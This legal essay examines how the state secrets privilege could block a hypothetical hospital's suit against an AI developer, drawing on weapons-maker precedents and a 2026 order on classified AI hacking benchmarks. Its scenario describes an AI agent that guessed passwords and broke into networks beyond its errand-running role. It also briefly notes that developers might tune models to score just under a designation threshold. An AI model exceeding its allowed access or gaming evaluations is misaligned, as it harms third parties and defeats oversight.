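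The government may not be able to fill these gaps. The Justice Department told Congress in 2013 that it might be unable to give the precise number of cases because it may have to litigate some of them under seal, the Federation of American Scientists reported. It said the attorney general had approved six claims between 2009 and 2013. One was in *Roule v. Petraeus*, which few people had recognized as a state secrets case. A covert CIA employee, suing under a pseudonym, alleged that the agency had discriminated against him because his wife was a foreign national of Asian ethnicity. The CIA's director claimed the privilege and the agency moved to dismiss, but the two sides then agreed to end the suit, so a study of judges' rulings could easily miss it.

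These gaps probably make the privilege look less powerful than it is, since a plaintiff who gives up after a threat to invoke it loses without a ruling. They also make it almost impossible to tell how often judges inspect the evidence, because in a sealed case the judge might have accepted a two-page declaration or spent a week reading documents.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable statistical study since Cassman's. An unofficial list of cases on the Federation of American Scientists website includes later ones, but it gives no success rates. One of them is *Sakab v. Al Jabri*, a lawsuit brought by a Saudi company. The director of national intelligence claimed the privilege in August 2021, and the court dismissed the case that December.

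### Interviews with 31 judges

Trenga, the judge who refused to dismiss the no-fly list case in 2014, interviewed 31 other federal judges about their practices, mostly in 2015. Twenty-seven sat on trial courts and four on appeals courts. About half had handled a state secrets claim, and all but one had dealt with classified information in some form. Trenga chose many of them for how much or how little national security experience they had, and he does not present them as a representative sample. They were also describing their own habits to a colleague, which may have made them sound more independent than they are.

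Trenga gave them a hypothetical case that resembles the hospital's. Jane, an engineer at a defense contractor, loses her security clearance and her job, apparently because of her estranged brother. She sues the contractor. The government intervenes, claims the privilege and asks the judge to dismiss the suit immediately.

The judges disagreed most about whether to read the underlying documents by default. Some would read them in every case, even if a senior official had sworn to a plausible danger. One of them asked how a judge could justify dismissing a case on an affidavit alone. Others would presume good faith and read the documents only if something looked wrong, such as a vague declaration or an excessively broad claim. A third group had no default. One said he would "go with his nose", and another admitted that it might depend on how much hell the plaintiff's lawyer raised. Several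 judges mixed these approaches, wanting to read the documents first but then deferring heavily to the government. Trenga does not say how many judges held each view, so his interviews, like the case counts, can't show how often judges read the documents.

Whatever their starting point, the judges said the kind of secret mattered most. Few wanted to probe claims about covert agents, sources or current investigations, which one described as "anything that can get someone killed". They found it harder to judge claims about past events, leaked information or the mosaic theory. A benchmark score would not identify a covert agent, but the government would probably rely on the mosaic theory to keep the score secret.

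The plaintiff's claim also affects how closely judges examine the evidence. Most would look more closely in a constitutional case than in a purely economic one, and more closely if the injury was serious. This puts the hospital at a disadvantage if its suit is mainly about the cost of broken scanners. Its lawyers would do better to show how the breakdown harmed patients, if it did.

The hospital might also benefit from a careless government filing. Several judges distrusted declarations that gave conclusions without details, and one called them a "red flag". All of them would look more closely if they suspected that officials were hiding something illegal or embarrassing.

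Experience seemed to make judges more willing to examine the withheld evidence. One remembered being "bowled over" by the first highly classified material he read, when he could not tell which parts were really sensitive, but he learned to do so fairly quickly. Two judges with little national security experience described themselves as "ill-equipped" to second-guess the government. Trenga found no clear link between judges' willingness to look and their sex, military service or appointing president's party, though many of the most demanding judges had worked in law enforcement. With only 31 interviews, he could not test any of these patterns statistically.

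Experienced judges also thought that objecting to secrecy claims worked. One estimated that the government narrows its claim half the time when a judge objects. Another explained that officials often care less about protecting a fact than about protecting how they learned it. When how they learned it is irrelevant to the lawsuit, the government can sometimes supply an unclassified summary. The judges were not very worried about leaks from their chambers. Several with long experience said the government could never point to a leak that had come from a judge's private review.

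All 31 judges nonetheless had a high regard for declarations from agency heads. The most experienced were often the most confident that the government claims the privilege in good faith, even if its first claim is too broad. Even the most demanding accepted that they would eventually have to defer to a reasonable government judgment about danger. A plaintiff who draws an experienced judge can therefore expect a closer reading and perhaps a narrower privilege claim, but may still lose.

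Jane's case made some judges suspicious of her employer. They worried that a company with close ties to the government could get the government to claim the privilege and escape a legitimate lawsuit. They would want to know how often the government does this at a private party's request. The concern has some basis, since Donohue found scores of cases in which companies had argued that the state secrets doctrine applied, expecting the government to step in later. If the government intervenes in the hospital's suit, the hospital's lawyers should ask whether the developer invited it.

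## How state secrets end lawsuits against private companies

A developer can have good reason to want the government to intervene in a lawsuit, because the state secrets privilege can protect a company that has no right to claim it. Once a judge accepts the government's claim, neither side can use the evidence it covers, and the judge must decide whether the case can continue without it.

Elsea and Liu describe three situations in which judges end the suit:

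1. The plaintiff cannot make a prima facie case without the secret evidence. A prima facie case is enough evidence on each element of the claim to win if the defendant says nothing in reply.
2. The defendant cannot present a valid defense without the secret evidence.
3. Both sides might manage without it, but the secrets are so mixed up with the other evidence that any trial would risk exposing them.

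Any privilege can leave a plaintiff without a prima facie case. The other two grounds are more unusual, because they can defeat a plaintiff who already has enough unclassified evidence to win.

### The attack on the Stark

The closest precedents for the hospital's suit are product liability suits against weapons makers. Those plaintiffs wanted much the same records as the hospital does, including test results and evidence of what the manufacturer knew.

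On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, an Iraqi fighter jet hit the U.S.S. Stark, a Navy frigate in the Persian Gulf, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried the Phalanx, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. David Zuckerbraun, representing the estate of one of the sailors, sued General Dynamics, Raytheon and four other companies over the ship's defenses. In one count of the trial court case, *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics*, he accused General Dynamics of negligently carrying out reliability tests and fraudulently concealing the results.

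The government intervened, and Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett claimed the privilege over information about the ship's weapons and the rules on when its commander could use them. His public declaration listed the secrets system by system. For one set of electronic countermeasures, they included test data "revealing deficiencies in the system which have not yet been corrected". Those are the results that someone suing over a defective product most needs, and the Navy had an obvious reason to keep them from an enemy.

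In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal because Zuckerbraun had no prima facie case. He would have had to show what the systems were supposed to do, whether the crew tried to use them, and whether they failed because of the companies' negligence. The judges thought nobody could even dispute these questions without classified data. Zuckerbraun wanted discovery to look for other evidence, but he had not named a reliable source, and the judges expected him to find nothing better than "dockside rumor".

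He also wanted a judge to examine the evidence privately. The court saw no point in that either, reasoning that any document on the topics in Garrett's declaration was privileged and any other document was irrelevant. This assumes that disclosing any document on a listed topic would be dangerous, which is what a private examination is supposed to check.

Other families, suing over the deaths of 23 of the sailors, offered more evidence in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. They produced 2,500 pages that they said were already public, including eleven congressional reports and sworn statements from the Stark's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The judges agreed that a jury might find problems in how General Dynamics had made and tested the Phalanx, or even wrongdoing. They still ruled that the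 families had no prima facie case, because the public evidence described the system's general limits but not what its designers intended it to do in the situation the Stark had faced.

The hospital is in a better position than the plaintiffs in the Phalanx case. It can use the developer's instructions and marketing to show that the agent was supposed to run errands without breaking into other people's networks. The Navy had classified nearly everything that mattered about the Phalanx, but the only obvious government secret in the hospital's case is one benchmark score. The hospital's lawyers could leave out that score and use the pre-release test to prove what the developer knew.

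The Fifth Circuit added that it would have dismissed the suit even if the families had made a prima facie case, because cross-examination might have led their witnesses to reveal secrets about the Phalanx. The judges relied partly on *Fitzgerald v. Penthouse* (1985), a libel suit by a former Navy contractor who had experimented with dolphins to design torpedoes. *Penthouse* had accused him of distributing classified information about the work, and he planned to call a Pentagon official to testify that the information was not classified. But if the official answered freely about one fact and the government then objected to a question about the next, listeners could guess that the second fact was secret.

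This is harder for the hospital to plan around. It can leave the benchmark score out of its exhibits, but the engineers who have to explain why the agent was still guessing passwords at launch may also be the ones who know the score.

The day before a hearing, government lawyers showed the trial judge classified documents. They told the families' lawyers only that day, and nobody made a transcript. The Fifth Circuit criticized the short notice but called the error harmless because it had not relied on the documents or any other secret evidence. A court can therefore end a suit like this without privately reviewing secret evidence.

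### When the company cannot defend itself

The Stark families lost partly because they could not prove their claims, but Akiko White probably could have proved hers. Her husband, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq on April 2, 2003, when an American Patriot missile hit his plane and killed him. She sued Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, alleging that the system mistook friendly planes for enemy missiles alarmingly often and that Raytheon knew it.

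The suit had reached discovery when the Secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, claimed the privilege over the Patriot's technical details and the rules for firing it. Raytheon wanted to argue that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and that its soldiers could have prevented the accident by following procedure. It also wanted to use the government contractor defense, which can protect a company that makes military equipment. The company has to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the company warned the government of any dangers only the company knew about. Raytheon said it could not prove any of this without the secret material.

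Judge Richard Stearns of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts received a classified declaration from Geren on December 10, 2008, and dismissed the suit a week later. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), he accepted that White could make a prima facie case from public information, but he saw "no practical means" of giving Raytheon a fair defense without revealing state secrets.

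The best argument for this result is that a court should not hold a company liable if secret evidence would clear it. In *Molerio v. FBI*, the 1984 case about the rejected job applicant, the appeals judges had read the FBI's secret reason for turning him down and knew it was lawful. They wrote that it would be "a mockery of justice" to let a jury conclude otherwise.

But the judges in *Molerio* knew that the defense was true, whereas Stearns never found that Raytheon's was. He had read an official's account of why disclosure would be dangerous and concluded that the secret information was relevant and necessary to both sides. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had described a stricter test a year earlier in *In re Sealed Case* (2007), which Stearns quoted in a footnote. Under that test, a judge privately reviews the privileged record and decides whether the truth would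 give the defendant a valid defense. The judge must also think that a trial without that defense would probably end in the wrong verdict.

The difference matters because a defendant can nearly always describe a defense that depends on secrets, and many of those defenses would fail at trial. The Fourth Circuit has accepted a looser test. In its ruling on a suit over the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, SecurityWeek reported, Judge Albert Diaz wrote that there was "no conceivable defense" that would not reveal how the program worked. In dissent, Judge Diana Gribbon Motz objected to the "sweeping proposition" that a court could dismiss such a suit with so little judicial review. The defendant in that case was the government, but a private company could make the same argument.

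The rule favors defendants. In an ordinary lawsuit, a company that loses the evidence for a defense has to defend itself without that evidence. Trenga recounts that some judges have wanted the privilege to work the same way, "as though a witness had died", so that neither side gains from the secrecy. Under the approach in *White*, the plaintiff loses whether the secrets were needed to prove the claim or to defend against it.

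Raytheon's position was unusually strong because it built the Patriot for the Army. In another missile case, *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit first on the ground that the contractor was immune, so the company did not need the privilege. The hospital's developer sold its agent commercially and could not claim that the military had approved the design. It would need another defense that depended on secrets, such as that the classified benchmark showed the model was poor at hacking and that it reasonably relied on the result. A judge who followed *In re Sealed Case* would check the score before dismissing the suit on that basis.

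### No penalty for the missing evidence

The hospital might hope the jury could at least draw a conclusion from the missing evidence. Courts sometimes allow an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence. In a civil suit, for instance, jurors may draw one when a party refuses to answer questions for fear of self-incrimination.

According to Trenga, judges agree that a plaintiff cannot benefit from any adverse inference when the government claims the state secrets privilege. If the government keeps the benchmark score out of the case, the hospital's lawyers cannot tell the jury that the score must have been alarming.

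This rule seems fair when the defendant is a private company, because the developer may have been willing to hand over the score and should not be held liable for the government's decision to withhold it. Yet the case Trenga cited for the rule, *Monarch Assurance v. United States*, was a suit against the government itself, so fairness to private defendants cannot be the whole explanation. Courts also do not want to penalize the government for protecting secrets, and the Supreme Court had already refused to do so in *Reynolds*, where the government withheld the accident report.

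Combined with *White*, the rule favors the company. A jury may not assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the company, but a judge may dismiss the suit because that evidence might have helped it.

### Leaving both sides where they stood

The Supreme Court last ruled on what happens when state secrets block a defense in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1988, the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth plane for aircraft carriers, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The project fell almost two years behind, and in January 1991 the Navy canceled it and then demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had caused the delay by not sharing what it knew about building stealth aircraft.

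The government gave ten members of the companies' litigation team access to secret information about two earlier stealth planes, and four of them could see even the most sensitive parts. At a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official still revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Copies of the testimony circulated widely, and lawyers quoted it in public court filings, before security officials noticed a month later. Another deposition that July caused more leaks. These leaks are much better evidence of the danger of a trial than the predictions in *Bareford*, and they show that security clearances do not protect secrets if a witness says too much.

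A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the government pursue its claim while secrecy blocked the companies' defense. It also denied the companies the $1.2 billion they had won at an earlier stage. The companies kept the $1.35 billion, and neither side got anything more. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, called this outcome "rough, very rough" equity.

This usually favors whoever has the money when the suit begins, even though it sounds neutral. Here the companies had the money. In the hospital's suit the developer would have it, and the hospital would have to pay for its own scanners.

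There are good reasons not to extend the decision that far. Scalia based it on the courts' power to shape remedies in government contract disputes, not on the rules of evidence the Court applied in *Reynolds*. He also reasoned, in a passage Elsea and Liu quote, that both parties "must have assumed the risk" that secrets would make their contract unenforceable in court. Companies that build stealth aircraft can allow for that risk in their payment terms, but the hospital had no contract with anyone.

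The decision also requires the blocked defense to have enough evidence behind it to make a prima facie case, which should rule out a defense that a company invents to provoke a secrecy claim. A blocked issue does not necessarily end the whole suit. If the government had two independent reasons for canceling a contract and secrets affected the contractor's answer to only one, a court could still decide the other. Scalia also left room for later courts to refine the rule when the facts differ significantly.

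### A shipping magnate and two aviation experts

Judges have dismissed suits against weapons makers, which work for the government and build things that are obviously secret. They have also dismissed private suits in which no weapon was at issue, and in one of those the public still does not know what the secret was.

Victor Restis, a Greek shipping businessman, sued the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran for defamation in 2013, after it accused him of involvement in illegal exports of Iranian oil. More than a year later, the U.S. government intervened and asked the judge to dismiss the case, but would not say which agency was claiming the state secrets privilege. Restis's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, had argued that no privilege could cover documents the group had written itself or received from other private sources. He complained that the group could "hide behind the U.S. Government",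 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Private Lawsuit Jeopardizes State Secrets, US Says*. The government said it was seeking dismissal only to protect national security, not on the group's behalf.

In *Restis v. American Coalition Against Nuclear Iran* (2015), Judge Edgardo Ramos of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York checked the government's state secrets claim more carefully than the appeals judges had in the Stark cases. He met government lawyers privately twice before they formally claimed the privilege and asked them numerous questions. Later, he read classified declarations and documents. He dismissed the suit because continuing it would inevitably risk disclosing the secrets, even if Restis could prove his case without them. Ramos acknowledged that the dismissal was especially harsh because the plaintiffs "cannot be told why" they lost.

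Restis had asked Judge Ramos to let his lawyers see the government's filings if they obtained security clearances. Ramos refused, following appeals courts that worried a lawyer's duty to a client would make it harder to keep the secrets. Six civil liberties and transparency groups supported Restis in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Intervenor* (2014). They pointed out that lawyers with clearances already handled classified evidence in other civil cases, including those of Guantánamo detainees. They also wanted the judge to allow discovery of unclassified evidence first, and to dismiss the case only if it became certain that it could not proceed without the secrets.

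Restis also objected that in the earlier private cases the parties had been government contractors or employees, and the presence of secrets had been obvious from the claims. Ramos accepted this description but ruled that the information mattered, not who was suing whom. His closest precedent was *Terex v. Fuisz*, another private defamation suit in which the government had kept the agency's name secret. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ramos said that the *Terex* court granted a protective order after a witness declined to answer some deposition questions, but not that it dismissed the suit.

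In the second, more conventional suit, two aviation experts, Scott Wever and his brother, sued a former business partner for $69 million in Virginia. They said the partner had used their expertise to win a transportation contract in a war zone and then dropped them, according to Law360's *Wever et al v. AECOM National Security Programs, Inc. et al* (2017). The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation* (2017) called the government's intervention "a rare move". The government argued that all three grounds for dismissal applied.

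The judge agreed on all three and dismissed the suit in June 2017, as another law firm, Wiley, recounts in *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration* (2020). Wiley warns that some companies may treat the chance of such a dismissal as permission to use "sharp elbows" against business partners. Plaintiffs can also exploit secrecy by threatening to expose classified information unless the other side settles.

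*Restis* is more worrying for the hospital than *Wever*, which involved a classified government contract. Under *Restis*, a developer would not have to be a government contractor for state secrets to end the suit, and the hospital might never learn which of its five requests had caused the problem.

### Suits that survived a secrecy claim

In *In re Sealed Case*, a federal drug agent accused two US officials of illegally eavesdropping on him. The D.C. Circuit accepted that some of the evidence was privileged but let part of the suit continue because the agent could make a prima facie case without that evidence. The court said a judge should dismiss a suit for lack of a prima facie case only if the plaintiff is "manifestly unable" to make one without the secrets. It also allowed the trial judge to use methods from criminal cases, which, Trenga notes, include redactions and unclassified summaries.

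This was the same dispute as *Horn v. Huddle*. If the appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the whole suit, the trial judge would have had no reason to look at the case again and discover the government's misrepresentation two years later.

A private military contractor also failed to end a suit in *Al-Shimari v. CACI*. Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators there. The Defense Department claimed the privilege three times, and the judge upheld each claim. CACI then argued, much as Raytheon had, that it could not defend itself, partly because the identities of the plaintiffs' interrogators were secret. The judge ruled that the case could go to trial with protective measures. According to the Wiley newsletter, the government took no position on whether the case had to end. It would be useful for the hospital's lawyers to ask the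 government early whether it thinks their case must end, because officials may want to protect a secret without caring who wins.

In *Hepting v. AT&T* (2006), AT&T's customers accused the company of helping the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants. The case was one of dozens that followed after this surveillance became public in 2005. The government intervened, claimed the state secrets privilege and asked the judge to dismiss the case.

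The judge, Vaughn Walker, read the government's classified filings and refused to dismiss the suit. AT&T and the government had already said so much in public that he considered the subject of the suit "hardly a secret", and he would not "defer to a blanket assertion of secrecy". Trenga adds that Walker considered appointing an expert to help him assess the danger of disclosing particular evidence. Such an expert could be valuable in an AI case, where a judge may not know what a foreign intelligence service could learn from a model's score on a hacking test.

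The government appealed, but Congress changed the law before the Ninth Circuit could decide whether Walker was right. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 gave telephone companies immunity for past help with the surveillance program. Elsea and Liu explain that a court had to dismiss a suit promptly if the attorney general certified either that the company had helped after receiving written assurances that the program was lawful and authorized by the president, or that it had not provided the alleged help. Federal courts then dismissed most of the suits against the companies, including many that the privilege had not been enough to end.

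## When AI test results could become state secrets

The Phalanx and the Patriot were military products, so nobody doubted that the government had some control over their test data. But an AI developer's test results start out as private records about a commercial product. The state secrets privilege can cover them only if the government has some connection to the information, and a 2026 executive order creates several such connections.

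### How the government gets test results

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency share responsibility for the work. The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models.

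The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this puts an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body, in charge of judging commercial products. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order disclaims any power to require a license.

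The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the hospital's developer or an outside evaluator could have received a classified score. The order also mentions nondisclosure requirements, but in a clause about the government's access to models, so they seem meant mainly to stop officials from leaking the developer's secrets. Like the evaluators' contracts, these requirements would not create a privilege. The hospital also could not use the order to demand the score from the NSA, because the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

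Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents in August. The framework covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If the hospital's developer did so, the government's score would be hard to dismiss as the result of testing an early version.

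The Commerce Department has a separate arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the department's standards agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results. The report also notes that companies in the new framework may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). So a developer may end up giving the government its own evaluation records along with the model.

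Three days after the order, Trump issued a presidential memorandum telling defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing. Records of joint tests could be the hardest for a court to treat as either the government's or the company's, since both would have helped make them.

The government can also act without a developer's cooperation. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Commerce Department issued a directive on June 12, 2026, that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that it had never used on an AI model, and lifted the controls on June 30. Export controls limit which foreigners may receive a technology, but they do not create a privilege to withhold evidence in court.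 If the hospital's developer were under such controls, the hospital might have to choose American experts to read the test records.

### The suit over the secret framework

The framework might explain who owns the results of a government test and what a developer may do with them, but the White House has not published it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. An unnamed official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it.

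Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on September 1. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, which still included the framework's text. On October 30, the government answered that it would withhold everything it had found, 30 records totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's index of the records, which has three kinds of entry:

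- the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which discusses legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI labs, almost all of them emails, naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a model.

The government says the framework and the messages are exempt partly because releasing them could cause "grave damage to national security". As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim.

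This is an odd claim to make about the framework, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the official said in August that the framework was not classified. Perhaps the official was wrong, or the seven pages repeat something from the classified benchmark. The government may also have classified the document later. The general rules on classification allow this even after a FOIA request, but only if a senior official is personally involved or directs the decision. The judge can ask which of these happened. Under FOIA, judges must decide the matter afresh and may read the records privately, so Protect Democracy has a clearer right to a judge's inspection than a plaintiff has under *Reynolds*.

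The messages to the labs matter more to the hospital. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to it. It is therefore claiming national security secrecy for records based on information that apparently came from private companies. The claim may fail, but it suggests that the government thinks such secrecy can cover private information.

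Even if the government wins, the hospital could still ask its developer for the framework. A FOIA exemption lets the government withhold a record from the general public, but it doesn't create a privilege against a litigant. To block the request, the government would have to intervene and satisfy *Reynolds*. The framework could help the hospital's case. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary programs that most of an industry joins to become standards of care, so if the developer skipped a review that its competitors accepted, the hospital could cite that as evidence of negligence.

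### Who made the information

Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets the general rules on classification. An authorized official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fit one of several categories, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage a leak could do. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

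The benchmark easily meets these conditions. The government wrote the questions, ran the test and set the threshold, so it can classify all of these and the score.

It is harder for the government to classify information it merely receives. If a developer sends an agency its own test report, the agency can classify its staff's analysis of the report, but receiving the developer's results does not make the agency their owner. Under the government's long-standing security rules for contractors, information a company develops privately is eligible for classification only if the company used classified information it had been given or the government first acquired a proprietary interest in the work. The framework's text is worth obtaining because a clause giving the government rights in test results could make records classifiable that otherwise would not be.

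The general rules don't cover a developer's own test if the government neither paid for it nor contributed to it, no matter how alarming the results are.

| Information | Example from the hospital's case | Can the government classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The government made it | The benchmark score | Yes |
| The company wrote it using classified information | Emails that repeat the score | Yes, the parts that reveal the classified information |
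| The company made it alone and sent the government a copy | The pre-release test, if the developer submitted it for review | Generally not, unless the government acquires an interest in it |
| The company made it alone and kept it | The pre-release test, if the developer never submitted it | Not under the general rules |

Two older laws cover more private work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no government connection. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979, the government used this law to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so the higher courts never decided whether the law is constitutional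 when applied to private work. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon could create born-secret records without speaking to an official.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency thinks publishing it would harm national security, even if the government owns no part of it. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The Act would cover a new hacking technique that a developer tried to patent, but not a log of what an AI agent did to a hospital.

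This act also led to an unusual ruling on the privilege in *Halpern v. United States* (1958), where an inventor sued for compensation over a secret device for avoiding radar. The Second Circuit held that a trial behind closed doors was possible despite the secrets, because Congress was unlikely to have promised inventors compensation while leaving them unable to sue for it. The 1979 dispute over a cryptographic device also arose under this act, but there the same court blocked discovery. *Halpern* would not help the hospital much, since no statute promises compensation to the victims of an AI agent.

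### Secrets without a stamp

A document can be privileged even if the government has not classified it, because under *Reynolds* the judge asks whether disclosure would be dangerous. Classification is some evidence of danger but does not settle the question. So although the government cannot classify the hospital's pre-release test, it could still try to keep the test out of court.

The hospital's best reply is that the formal requirements aren't met. The head of the department that has control over the matter must claim the privilege, and no department controls a test that a private company designed, ran and stored on its own computers. It would be risky to rely too heavily on this argument, because the shipping magnate's lawyer in *Restis* said much the same about the advocacy group's files and lost. But nobody outside that case knows whether the files contained information from the government,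 so *Restis* is weak authority for a privilege claim over purely private work.

There is also the practical objection that the developer could publish the pre-release test after the hearing, unless some other law stops it. It would be strange for a court to keep the test from the hospital's lawyers, who would read it under a protective order, when the developer is free to show it to everyone. A judge should at least ask why the government has left the developer that freedom if disclosing the test is so dangerous.

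### National security in two other AI lawsuits

The government entered two lawsuits against AI companies in 2026, siding with the companies and citing national security both times. It did not claim the state secrets privilege in either filing.

The first concerns air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI in April, alleging that it ran gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. The turbines power xAI's Colossus 2 data center. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the number of turbines grew from 18 in summer 2025 to 57 by June 2026.

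In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asked the judge to let it join the NAACP's Clean Air Act suit and then to dismiss the suit. The Act lets private citizens sue polluters and lets the government join such a suit at any time. The department argued that the right to join a suit includes the right to end it. The NAACP was seeking penalties payable to the U.S. Treasury, and the department said that Article II of the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to decide when to enforce federal law.

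National security was the background to this argument. In its motion, the government warned that the NAACP was trying to "shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations. It relied on a Pentagon declaration that the "continued operation and availability" of xAI's model was "paramount" to national security, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. But the government was not trying to keep any evidence secret, and *Reynolds* is not among the more than 40 cases the motion cites.

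The government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. When the judge had not ruled by September 18, the government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed. xAI, which develops the Grok model, supported the appeal with a brief stating that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". The appeals court declined to pause the case.

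On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but held that it could not end the suit by itself (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). She saw no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that gave it that power, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Four days later, the government filed a complaint asking her to declare that it did have the power (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). On October 30, she denied xAI's motion to dismiss and held that citizen suits under the act do not violate Article II (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

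The government could not use the same argument against the hospital, because the hospital is suing over its own damaged scanners, not enforcing a federal statute on the public's behalf. To stop that suit on national security grounds, officials would probably have to claim the privilege. The xAI case is still a bad sign for plaintiffs, because it shows that the government will go to some lengths to protect an AI company the military depends on.

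xAI's brief could also matter in a later case. By announcing that the military uses Grok to choose targets, the company made that fact harder to call a secret. But it also described itself as close to the government, and in *Zubaydah* the contractors' closeness to the CIA was the reason why their testimony would have counted as official confirmation. If an xAI agent had damaged the hospital's scanners, the government could quote the brief in support of a privilege claim.

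The other filing was about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training AI models on its articles. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case, which lets the government give its views without joining the suit. As Waldvogel (2026) reported in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*, the department argued that this training was fair use, a defense for copying that transforms a work. It called the success of the American AI industry an important national security interest and warned that licensing fees would hurt smaller companies. The Times replied that the administration was siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies" against the people whose work they had taken.

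A judge can ignore a statement of interest, and this one was not about withholding evidence. The discovery disputes in that case are about commercial secrecy and users' privacy.

The government does not seem to have claimed the state secrets privilege over an AI developer's evaluation records in any public case. A claim in a sealed case would be easy to miss, though, and the classified benchmark is so new that few injured people could have sued over a model tested on it.

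### The score, the emails and the developer's test

If the government claims the privilege, the hospital will probably lose the benchmark score as evidence. The best argument for secrecy is that scores could reveal the threshold for designating a covered frontier model, and this holds even if everyone knows the model is good at hacking. Suppose the hospital's agent scored 62 out of 100 and the NSA did not designate it. If another lawsuit revealed that a designated model had scored 70, anyone could work out that the threshold was probably between 62 and 70. A developer who wanted to avoid designation could then try to make a model score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn roughly what level of ability worries the US government.

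This harm is real but modest, and a judge would probably accept it. Under *Reynolds*, a protective order would not then give the hospital's lawyers access to the score.

The hospital has a better chance of getting the emails. A sentence that repeats the score is as secret as the score, because classification rules also cover copies and paraphrases. But the engineer's proposal to stop the agent from guessing passwords and the manager's reply that this would delay the launch both describe the company's own product. A judge could black out the score and give the hospital the rest.

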